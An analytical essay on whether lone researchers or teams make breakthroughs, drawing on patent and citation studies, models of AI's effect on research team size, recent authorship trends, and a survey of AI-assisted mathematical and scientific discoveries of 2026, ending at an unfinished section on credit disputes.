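Lone inventors also did better if they had often worked with others before. For inventions that are hard to divide, those with many past collaborators could even outperform teams, while those who had never collaborated tended to do poorly. An inventor can ask former colleagues for their opinions without needing to agree with them on every detail, and so gets some of a team's benefits with little of the effort of coordinating one. The most successful lone inventors are therefore not very isolated, even though their patents don't list the people they consult.

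If the effort of coordinating is what holds teams back, anything that reduces it should help them. Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026), by the researchers behind the historical patent study, makes this argument and suggests that AI collaboration tools could now do what the research laboratory did a century ago. Chan's results suggest a limit, because although better tools may make an idea quicker to explain, a person who has the whole design in mind doesn't have to explain it.

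In a model in the supplement that partly compares different inventors with one another, patents assigned to an organisation were more likely to be breakthroughs. When Chan and his colleagues compared each inventor's assigned patents only with the same inventor's unassigned ones, the difference disappeared. So firms may mostly employ people who are already good, rather than making them better. But inventors who leave a firm keep the skills and contacts they gained there, and this comparison would not count them as a benefit of working there.

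### Per patent and per person

Comparing each inventor's solo work with their team work removes differences between people, but not between projects. Inventors may work alone on minor improvements and recruit help for promising projects, which would make teams look better than they are. They may also recruit help for problems they have already failed to solve alone, which would make teams look worse. The data don't show which happens more often, and the difference between solo and team work is under one percentage point.

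All these studies compare breakthrough rates per patent or per paper. That is the right comparison for someone choosing which patent to bet on, but a research manager has a fixed number of people and needs to know the rate per person. Suppose a team of two has a 5% chance of a breakthrough on each patent, and a person working alone has a 4.2% chance. If the two work separately and each finishes one patent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.958², or about 8%. To produce as many breakthroughs per person, the team would have to finish about 1.7 patents in the time each member would need to finish one alone. It is hard to tell from patents whether real teams are that fast, because patents list the inventors but not the hours they worked.

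The same adjustment shrinks the advantage of team papers. In 2000, a team paper had 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper but, on average, more than three authors, so it earned fewer citations per author. Teams still lead among the most cited papers, where their advantage of 6.3 to 1 is larger than the number of authors on a typical team paper. This calculation understates the advantage of teams if most co-authors do less work than a solo author, which is surely common. It still fits the rest of the evidence quite well, because teams seem to have the largest advantage on problems that no individual could solve.

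### Small teams and disruption

Citation counts show how much later researchers used a paper, but not whether it changed the direction of their field. A much better measurement of a known quantity and a theory that makes an older one obsolete could both earn 500 citations. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised a measure that tells them apart, now usually called the *disruption index*. It looks at whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors or together with them:

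D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If nᵢ = 6, nⱼ = 2 and nₖ = 2, then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when the paper has completely replaced its references in later citations.

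Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. For software, they used 16 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and counted copies of a project by other developers instead of citations (Wu, *Small Teams Disrupt*). In all three fields, smaller teams produced more disruptive work and larger teams were more likely to develop existing ideas. The gap was widest among the most influential work. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular papers and attracted attention quickly, while small teams drew on older work and attracted attention later, if at all.

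The Conversation quotes John Walsh, who studies the sociology of innovation, as saying that the effect of team size appears even between one and ten people. So it isn't limited to the contrast between lone thinkers and the huge collaborations that run particle accelerators. He attributes this to small teams having less money and fewer careers at stake, which makes it easier to take a chance. Wu and his colleagues found that most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, and that differences in topic and research design explained only a little of it.

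To check the index, the researchers looked at papers whose importance or purpose was already clear. The Scientist reports that Nobel-winning papers tended to fall in the top 2% for disruption, while review articles, which summarise other people's work, came in the bottom 46%. One exception is the 1995 paper in which Wolfgang Ketterle's group reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted seventy years earlier. Ketterle shared a Nobel prize for this work, but the paper scores well below zero because most papers that cite it also cite earlier work.

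Wu and his colleagues' result is consistent with the finding that teams write more of the most cited papers. Teams are more likely to make breakthroughs in the sense of discoveries with enormous later influence, while small teams and individuals are more likely to make discoveries that displace older work. Ketterle's condensate was the first kind of breakthrough, since it confirmed an old theory and gave many physicists new research to do.

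Critics have since argued that faults in citation data distort the index. One problem is that reference lists have grown longer. An author who would once have cited only the new paper now also cites one of the older ones, out of thoroughness or because software makes it easy. Another is that databases sometimes lose a paper's references. Nobody can then appear to have cited them, and the paper gets a perfect score for disruption if anyone cites it at all. The ten-paper example shows how much either can matter:

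| Situation | Cite only the paper | Cite the paper and its references | Cite only the references | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Three authors add an older reference | 3 | 5 | 2 | −0.2 |
| The database loses the paper's references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These faults probably don't affect teams of all sizes equally, so they could make small teams look more disruptive than they are. Older papers had fewer authors and shorter reference lists, so a comparison across decades could link small teams to disruption even if team size made no difference. Following the same scientist doesn't entirely solve this, because teams and reference lists both grow over a career. Short items such as letters and notes often have one author and few or no references, which could inflate the apparent disruptiveness of solo work. A fair test would compare papers of the same kind from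 the same field and year, with similar numbers of references, and discard any whose references are missing. If the gap between small and large teams is much narrower in that test, the original result was partly an artefact.

In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and fund many small, largely unconnected projects. The disruption index alone would be weak support for this advice, but the case for having many independent decision-makers also supports it, and that case applies to groups of three as well as to people working alone.

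## Whether AI replaces collaborators

Nearly all the patents and papers in those studies date from a time when a researcher who wanted help had to find another person. Language models can now write code, check algebra and search the literature, which co-authors and research assistants used to do. If teams needed collaborators mostly for that work, they should shrink. But this help also lets a research group take on more projects, for which it may want more people.

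In *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, Lemire (2026), a software performance expert, expects research teams to shrink. Until now, a professor would typically write a research plan, win funding for perhaps five years and spend most of it on graduate students, who carried out the plan. Lemire argues that if the plan is good, the professor can now give it to an AI as a prompt. Lemire predicts many more solo authors and thinks access to the best AI will matter far more than having lots of well-paid students.

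The comparison with tractors depends on demand. Tractors let each person farm more land, and people only eat so much, so farming came to need fewer workers. Demand for research might grow much more than demand for food as research gets cheaper, and Lemire accepts that the world could then have more researchers.

### A laboratory that grows before it shrinks

In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, works out how these two effects combine. The model describes a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement and has a fixed amount of attention, and members who do the "execution", such as running experiments, writing code and developing proofs. Output depends on both:

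output = judgement^(1 − b) × execution^b

The exponent b measures the returns to execution and lies between 0 and 1. If b is 0.6, doubling execution raises output by only about 52%, because the leader has to spread the same attention over more work. The leader adds execution until the cost of another unit equals its value. When b is 0.6, the best amount of execution rises by about 2.5% for every 1% fall in its cost.

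If AI takes over a share s of the tasks at a fraction r of a person's cost, a unit of execution costs 1 − (1 − r)s of what it did before. For example, if AI costs a tenth as much as a person and does half the tasks, a unit costs 0.55 of the old price. The leader responds by running about 4.5 times as much execution (0.55^−2.5). People do half of it, so the laboratory needs about 2.2 times as many members as before.

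With b = 0.6 and r = 0.1, which are Fourie's benchmark values, and no tasks that only people can do, the whole path looks like this:

| Share of tasks AI does | Cost of a unit of execution | Execution, relative to the start | Members, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 0.17 | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 255 | 2.5 |
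| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the leader, so at 100% the laboratory is one researcher directing machines.

Headcount turns down because each further step of automation removes a larger fraction of the people who are left. Automating the first 1% of tasks removes 1% of the human work, while the lower cost expands the laboratory by more than 2%. At 93%, people do only about 7% of the work, so automating one more percentage point removes more than an eighth of it. The expansion from lower costs is just large enough to make up for that, and beyond 93% it no longer is. Fourie proves that headcount has at most one peak of this kind, and that it comes when the automated share reaches

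s* = (b − r) / (b(1 − r))

which is 0.5 / 0.54, or about 93%, at the benchmark values. If AI costs more than 60% as much as a person, there is no growth phase, and headcount falls from the start.

The long-run headcount is much higher if some tasks will always need a person. If 5% of tasks do, headcount still peaks at 6.5 times its starting level, but then settles at about 6.2 times. If 20% do, as might be true of a chemistry laboratory, headcount climbs to 4.8 times its starting level and stays there. The model therefore predicts lone researchers only in fields where AI can eventually do practically everything except lead.

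The size of the peak depends heavily on two assumptions in Fourie's model: that the extra output is as valuable as the original output, and that somebody will pay for all of it. At 93% automation, the laboratory produces about 15 times as much as it did at the start and spends about 15 times as much doing it. A laboratory with a fixed grant would shrink throughout, because it could afford only about 91% of its original members at 50% automation and 44% at 93%. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between, since successful ones can win more grants but no funder has an unlimited budget.

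*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about team size by holding the project fixed. In its model, adding people divides the work but increases coordination time, so each project has a best team size. For one large project, the best size is 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that work ten times as fast. The best size grows with the square root of the project's size, so the team would stay at 100 only if the project became 30 times as large. The two models differ mainly on whether researchers will use AI to finish the same work with fewer people or to attempt much more.

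### When the peak would come

Fourie turns the model into a dated forecast, which is unusual in this literature. The forecast applies to fields that need no physical work. To find them, Fourie scored 120 abstracts in each of 30 fields, giving zero to theory, simulation and software, and one to laboratory, clinical or field work. Only algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science, averaged exactly zero. Organic chemistry scored above 0.9.

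The next step is to estimate how much of the remaining work AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. Fourie assumes that AI's share of codifiable research tasks is a / (a + h), where a is METR's figure and h is the length of a typical research task. If a typical task takes 8 hours, AI's share reaches 93% when METR's figure is 100 hours.

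Nobody knows the right values, so Fourie ran 20,000 simulations with b between 0.4 and 0.8, r between 0.05 and 0.20, and h between 2 and 24 hours. Fourie's central forecast, the median of these simulations, is that teams in the two fields will stop growing in early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough, or in mid-2028 if they take between six months and two years to adopt it and publish the results.

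The forecast also depends on nearly complete adoption. When Fourie let long-run adoption vary between 80% and 100%, team size peaked in only half of the simulations. If mathematicians keep a tenth of the codifiable work for themselves because they enjoy it or don't trust the machine, their teams may keep growing.

Algebra's score of zero is another weak point, because it measures only physical work. The true share of tasks that only people can do could easily be 10%, counting the time mathematicians spend persuading one another that a result is interesting or correct. At the benchmark values, teams never peak if that share is above about 7%.

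Fourie found no effect of AI on team size through 2025. The test followed 2,279 senior researchers and covered 36,186 papers on 13 preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. The model predicted that author lists would at first grow faster for researchers whose work was less physical. The estimate was in the opposite direction but smaller than its margin of error, and provisional data to June 2026 also showed no effect.

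Fourie treats this as the baseline from before researchers adopted AI widely. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and most of the surge dated from the end of December 2025. His reading is fair, but the same result would appear if AI had no effect on teams, so it does not support the model. Papers through the end of 2029 will provide a better test. If AI has clearly passed the threshold by then and author lists in the two fields have not peaked, the model or one of the assumptions behind the dates is wrong.

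### More papers with one name on them

Authorship data already show a change, though not the one Fourie's model would suggest for this stage. Matsui looked at 26 fields and compared the yearly change in the share of solo papers before and after ChatGPT's release. Among peer-reviewed papers, the trend shifted towards solo work in 23 fields, though the solo share rose in 11, because a slower fall also counts as a shift.

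The shift was about 1.7 percentage points a year in mathematics, computer science and psychology, but roughly zero in chemistry and physics, where research depends on instruments and laboratory work. In the arts and humanities the solo share kept falling, but solo work was already normal there. This pattern across fields is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because the shift was largest where co-authors work mostly on a computer. Engineering seems to be an exception. Its shift was the largest, at 2.5 points a year, but fell to 0.65 when Matsui counted only journals and conferences that the database had covered throughout. Individual engineers did not become more likely to publish alone.

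Matsui also found that people who had only ever published with others had become more likely to write alone, so newcomers could not explain the change. The rebound was largest among authors who had published least. They mostly stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint papers, and their work after 2022 covered a range about 23% narrower than that of people publishing with co-authors. Solo papers also became slightly more computational. Many researchers seem to be doing a smaller piece of their usual work without the colleague who used to run the analysis.

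Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, has newer data from arXiv, the preprint server that most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use. The solo share there fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, and edged up to 11.2% in 2025. It then rose quickly:

| Quarter | Solo share, 2025 | Solo share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| April–June | 10.5% | 14.1% |
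| July–September | 11.1% | 17.0% |

The growth of computer science on arXiv does not explain the rise in the share of solo papers, because solo papers are rare in that field and its growth pulls the share down. The solo share also rose in all eight of the site's subject areas. Authors do not seem to be posting papers alone and adding colleagues later either, since only 511 of the 435,268 solo papers on the site in April 2022 had gained an author four years later.

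Solo papers have mostly added to team papers instead of replacing them. In the first quarter of 2026, there were 44% more solo papers and 17% more team papers than a year earlier. Solo papers made up about a quarter of the total increase.

Matsui and Alsudais agree on the direction but not on the timing. On arXiv the solo share kept falling for two years after ChatGPT's release, and the drop in 2024 was the largest since 2019. The sharp rise in 2026 fits better with the spread of agents that can run a whole analysis than with chatbots that help with drafting. Matsui's 2022 turning point may partly reflect how steep the earlier fall was, since any levelling off after a steep drop would show up as a large change in trend. Alsudais also counted articles in OpenAlex, the database Matsui used, and found that the solo share dropped from 30.0% in 2020 to 22.5% in 2022, then stayed between 20.9%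 and 23.0% until 2025. Matsui argues that the change in trend was not just a recovery from the pandemic, because the fields whose solo share had dipped most did not generally rebound most.

Neither study shows that AI caused the change, and some of the new solo papers may be worthless. AI makes it easy to produce a plausible paper, and a person doing that has no reason to share the credit. Matsui found the largest rebound among preprints, which could be a sign of this, although preprints also appear sooner after the work is done. The rebound persisted in a stricter selection of established journals. The next figures from arXiv will be harder to interpret, because since 1 October 2026 each person may submit only two new papers a month. This limit is stricter for solo authors, because a team can divide its submissions among its members.

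### What happens inside teams

Most papers still have several authors, and AI may be changing those teams too. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied about 145,000 team papers from the non-profit publisher PLoS and from Nature and related journals. They used software to estimate how much of each paper's text a language model had substantially changed. They matched papers that showed strong signs of AI writing with similar papers from the same journal and discipline that did not.

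The papers with signs of AI writing had slightly smaller teams, averaging 5.8 authors against 6.1 in the PLoS journals and 8.5 against 8.8 in the Nature group. The Nature sample is so much smaller that its gap could easily be chance, but that doesn't show that teams publishing in selective journals are unaffected. Signs of AI writing may also reflect how well the authors write English, and they are weak evidence of who did the research.

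Some journals require authors to state who did what. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) analyzes these statements from 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, fewer members of each team took part in any one activity than the earlier trend would suggest, especially in devising the study, carrying it out and writing it up. Each author also did a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with the others.

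AI seems to be replacing the second person on a task before it replaces the specialist. Researchers don't seem to be doing more kinds of work each, which we would expect if AI were turning them into generalists. A biologist with a language model may no longer need a colleague to help write the introduction, but still needs the statistician. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before. Established teams changed little, so AI may take years to have its full effect on collaboration.

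Other evidence links AI use to more human help. In Fourie's data on economics working papers, those that disclosed AI use had 0.55 more research assistants than those that disclosed none, which averaged 0.83. Fourie found this difference only among economists who used AI for research work such as coding and data preparation, not among those who used it only for writing. Papers that disclosed AI use were also about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices.

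This fits the growth phase in Fourie's model, in which easier analysis leads the economist to run more analyses, which somebody then has to check. But disclosure is voluntary, and only 468 of the 7,243 papers in the comparison disclosed AI use. An economist with an ambitious project may hire more people and use more AI without one causing the other. The data also include names but not hours, so two assistants might each be doing a quarter of the work that one used to do. Fourie cites a study by Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse of grant proposals, which also found larger teams where AI was involved.

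These findings are compatible if AI affects co-authors and assistants differently. Suppose an economist used to write with a colleague who was good at programming. With AI, the economist can write alone, double the size of the study and pay two students to check the results. The paper now has one author instead of two, but three people worked on it. Matsui would count it towards the return of solo work, and Fourie towards the growth of research staff.

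The shift towards solo work is strongest among preprints and weaker in peer-reviewed journals. Among journals and conferences that the database covered throughout, Matsui found that the decline of solo papers slowed sharply but did not reverse. Selective journals often want several kinds of evidence in one paper, and much of what they publish comes from laboratories where AI can't yet do the physical work. Author lists in big science are also so long that replacing a few data analysts with AI would hardly change them. The Transmitter's *The last two-author neuroscience paper?* notes that pairs of scientists announced many of the early big discoveries in neuroscience, whereas a 2015 estimate of the Higgs boson's mass had more than 5,000 authors.

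### One person with AI against two without

Authorship data can't show what would have happened if the same person had worked with a colleague instead of an AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this directly in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a field experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as the company's product teams normally do.

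Judges scored proposals from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than proposals from individuals without AI. Compared with the same individuals, people working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Individuals with AI therefore at least matched pairs without it, and on average a second person added very little once everyone had AI.

The AI seems to have supplied the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Without AI, technical people tended to propose technical solutions and commercial people commercial ones. With it, both groups proposed solutions that balanced the two. Singh and Fleming's work on patents suggested that teams had this advantage in combining knowledge.

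However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals that ranked in the top tenth. An average can hide this difference at the top, which matters for breakthroughs. Perhaps two people are better at recognising which of the AI's many suggestions is unusually good, though the experiment was not designed to find out why pairs did better.

The experiment was also very different from scientific research. Participants worked for about a day, judges scored proposals instead of finished products, and the AI was based on GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. A stronger model would presumably help both individuals and pairs more. A day is too short for some benefits of collaboration to appear, such as a colleague noticing in the third year that the whole approach is wrong.

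### More papers on fewer subjects

If AI lets people work without colleagues, each of them may produce more while science as a whole explores less. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and is the source of cpwalker's figures for a tripling of output and a slightly narrower range of topics. Scientists who used AI methods also received 4.8 times as many citations as others and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But engagement between AI-assisted papers that built on the same earlier work was 22% lower.

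Most of this evidence is about older machine learning, because the data go back to 1980. Those methods need large datasets, so researchers who use them concentrate on subjects with plentiful data, such as protein structures or satellite images. Language models can help with almost any subject, so they might not draw researchers to the same few. Still, the solo authors since 2022 in Matsui's study also cover a narrower range than people who work with colleagues, which suggests the newer tools have not yet broadened researchers' work.

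A modest narrowing of research topics could matter for breakthroughs, since obscure ideas are the most likely to go undiscovered. But the number of papers matters too. If scientists publish three times as many papers and the share on unpopular subjects falls from 10% to 9%, the number of papers on those subjects rises by 170%. AI would reduce exploration only if the narrowing outweighed the increase in output, or if the extra papers were mostly trivial.

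### What a solo paper shows about breakthroughs

A solo paper shows that one person could finish the work without crediting a co-author. It used to show roughly how much of the work that person had done, but Matsui points out that it no longer does if a language model ran the analysis. AI models aren't listed as authors, so a reader can't tell whether a mathematician proved a theorem or asked a model to prove it. Research assistants aren't listed either, though in every half-year from 2022 to 2026, between 27% and 32% of Fourie's institutional working papers credited one.

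The recent rise in solo papers is also a poor guide to who makes breakthroughs, because most papers are not breakthroughs. In 2000, a team paper was about six times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. If that ratio still held, a rise in the solo share of all papers from 11% to 17% would raise the solo share of these highly cited papers from about 2% to about 3%. If AI had closed the gap, it would be 17%. We can't tell from authorship data which is closer to the truth, and the citations needed to find out will take several years to accumulate.

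One reason to expect the lower figure for now is that the new solo authors are mostly people who had published little and are working on smaller parts of subjects they already knew. Their work is useful, but narrower work on familiar subjects seldom produces discoveries that displace older ideas. But a few researchers with excellent judgement could make many breakthroughs with AI while barely affecting the total number of solo papers. Lemire expects this and doubts that author lists will reveal it.

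In Fourie's model the leader's judgement is fixed, but most leaders acquired it by executing other people's projects as junior team members. Students learn where the data go wrong by writing the code themselves, and may not learn this by checking code that AI wrote. The researchers who benefit most from working alone today may be the ones who trained in teams, and if AI takes over the junior work, there could eventually be fewer such people.

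## Who made the AI-assisted discoveries of 2026

Authorship data cannot yet show who is making breakthroughs with AI, but the best-known AI-assisted discoveries of 2026 are few enough to examine who directed each one, whose model they used and who else was close to making the same discovery.

The table covers ten of them. Lean, which appears several times, is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs so that a computer can check every step. A dash marks a missing figure.

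| Discovery | Who directed the AI | Model | Scale | Who checked it | Closest human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 (April) | Liam Price, an amateur | ChatGPT, public | One prompt | Professional number theorists | A weaker bound from earlier years |
| Unit distance problem (May) | OpenAI staff | Unreleased | — | Outside mathematicians | People improved the result within weeks |
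| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | Jarred Sumner, Anthropic developer | Claude, unreleased | About 60 agents, a day and a half | Anthropic mathematicians, two outside experts, Lean | The papers it combined |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (September) | OpenAI staff | Unreleased | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Lean | Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on a related problem |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system (September) | Anthropic staff | Claude | About 950 agents, 21 hours | Function still unknown in early October | A Copenhagen team's unpublished finding |
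| 3SUM and shortest paths (October) | Anthropic, then two academics | Unreleased Anthropic model | — | The two academics, who strengthened it | Slightly faster algorithms |
| Origin of the elliptic-curve seeds (October) | Anthropic staff | Claude, unreleased | Under half an hour | Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty | Searches that followed a false lead |
| Historical ciphers (autumn) | Hobbyists | Public, including GPT-6 Astra | Six hours for one letter | Anyone who can read the result | Years of failed attempts |
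| Navier–Stokes, no outside force (November) | Tristan Buckmaster, New York University, and Levent Alpöge, Anthropic | Heavy AI assistance | — | Computer-checkable proof | OpenAI's September result |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge, Anthropic | Claude | Six weeks | Lean and several independent checkers | Alessandro Masullo's unfinished draft |

AI company staff directed six of the ten discoveries. Amateurs directed two, and university researchers had a large part in the other two. At least five came from unreleased models, and only two clearly came from models anyone could rent. This pattern favours the institutional view, but one of the six company discoveries came from a developer with no mathematical training, and another came largely from one man's persistence.

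### An amateur and Erdős problem 1196

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of them on a public website. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT problem 1196 from the list. He had been trying the problems to see what the model would do, and he didn't know this one's history.

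The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 5, 6} is not, because 3 divides 6. Erdős studied the sum of 1/(n log n) over the members n. In the 1960s he and two colleagues asked whether this sum can be noticeably more than 1 when every member is very large, and they expected it can't. The number theorist Jared Lichtman had come closest, proving that it can't be noticeably more than 1.40.

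ChatGPT's proof uses a random path that starts at an enormous number. Each step divides the current number n by a prime or a power of a prime. Each divisor q has probability Λ(q) / log n, where Λ(q) is the logarithm of the prime that q is a power of. These probabilities add up to 1. From 12, for example, the path moves to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%.

With suitable starting points, the chance that the path passes through any large number n is almost exactly 1/(n log n). Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can never contain two members of a primitive set. The chances of passing through the different members therefore add up to at most 1, which means the sum Erdős asked about is also at most 1, apart from an error that vanishes as the numbers grow.

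Λ is one of the most familiar functions in number theory, but specialists had apparently not thought of using it this way. The model's write-up was poor, and Lichtman, Terence Tao of UCLA and others had to work out what it meant before tidying it up.

The idea for the proof came from the model, after Price picked the problem and asked. He comes close to being a lone inventor because he worked without the support of an employer or laboratory. But he relied on OpenAI for the model, Bloom for a clear statement of the problem, and professionals to confirm that he had solved it. The result interested specialists but is probably too small to count as a breakthrough.

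Somebody else would almost certainly have found the proof soon, because other amateurs were working through the same list with the same kind of model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model finds the proof in 2% of attempts. An expert who tries five times has about a 10% chance of success, but if 200 amateurs try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The one who succeeds need not be any better than the other 199, so a solution by an amateur is weak evidence of unusual talent.

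### Who prompted Claude about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann suggested that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line. If they do, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most about √x × log x / 25, once x is above a few thousand. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

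In August 2026, Anthropic developer Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. By Anthropic's account, the model tried 650 ideas and none worked, so Sumner told it to try again. Its sub-agents then worked for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, reviewed one another's work and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published their finding. Sumner mostly sent encouragement.

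The agents proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous record of 41.6%, by combining several recent papers with one from 2000. This did not prove the hypothesis, and even 100% would not have been enough, because a finite number of exceptions, or a sufficiently sparse infinite set, would still make up 0% of the zeros. Anthropic did not expect the method to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

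The Korea Daily's account of who prompted Claude mixes up two events. Its summary line credits the solution to a high-school dropout who typed three words into Claude. The dropout was Sumner, and the words were presumably "believe in yourself". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees also used that phrase after a first run failed. But Sumner's prompts produced the 67.2% bound, not the proof. The body of the article correctly says that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced the proof with Claude on 20 November. The article also calls the rise from 41.6% to 67.2% progress on the hypothesis, which wrongly suggests that only a third of the work remained.

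Sumner wasn't an outsider in the way that Price was, since he had the unreleased model and two Anthropic mathematicians to check the answer.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Alpöge built on a competitor's result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's published timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November. Between those dates, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker statement, that every zero lies at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where zeros could occur.

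The OpenAI result drew on a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for simpler relatives of the zeta function. To limit how many solutions an equation has, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. The method is hard to apply to prime numbers because nothing obvious corresponds to this repeated vanishing. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

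Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting, where he was combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him from there. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. Marcus is probably right about the models of autumn 2026. Sumner asked Claude for a proof in August and got only the bound. But that is an imperfect test, because the model may have improved in the meantime and the October results did not yet exist.

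Alpöge had been learning the tools for this problem since he was a student, but he wrote that he had little command of one of the theories the proof needs. Claude supplied that knowledge. In terms of Jones's burden of knowledge, the model filled the role of a specialist colleague.

His other results this year are good evidence that individuals matter. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how he used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which systems of polynomials can be run backwards. On 23 August he announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a long-standing question in geometry. Quanta Magazine reports that a few days earlier he and Buckmaster had found a singularity in the Euler equations of fluid flow. With the two November proofs, he has produced five major results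 in about four months. Many other people at Anthropic can presumably use the same models but have not produced comparable results. However, few of them are number theorists, and a company may give more computing power to someone who has already succeeded.

Alpöge was the only author of the announcement, so he counts as a lone inventor unless Claude counts as a co-inventor. But his employer supplied the model, his salary and expert colleagues, and volunteers elsewhere did much of the checking.

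Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper, because a prose draft had run past 250,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running the whole proof through Lean's own checker and a second, independently written checker. The second checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran similar checks, and within a day the Lean community had declared "full confidence" in the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

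The proof is correct, but people are still working to understand it. Maier noted two days after the announcement that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with three AI models, still takes thirteen steps from the Lean code without proving them.

### Whether somebody else would have proved it

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft in which Alessandro Masullo tries to prove the same result by a different method. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that the draft took twelve years of work and that Vakil released it before a planned year of editing and review. Masullo says he did not use AI, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026).

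Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, adds that Masullo had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier, so his attempt was independent. It is not yet clear whether it is a proof, because Masullo himself says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has problems. If it holds up, the Riemann hypothesis will be a multiple discovery, proved by one man with AI and another without it within about a year.

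OpenAI is the other likely candidate, since it had published the starting point of Alpöge's argument and was already using thousands of agents on famous problems. Without Alpöge, OpenAI or someone else would very likely have finished the proof within a year or two, so his counterfactual impact is probably much smaller than his fame suggests.

Hardly anyone expected this, however. Shortly before the announcement, a forecasting site still predicted a solution in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz, and in July its estimate had been in the 2040s. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI assistance. A problem can evidently be ready to be solved without most experts noticing, which makes it harder to use expert opinion to judge which discoveries are inevitable.

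### Disputes over credit

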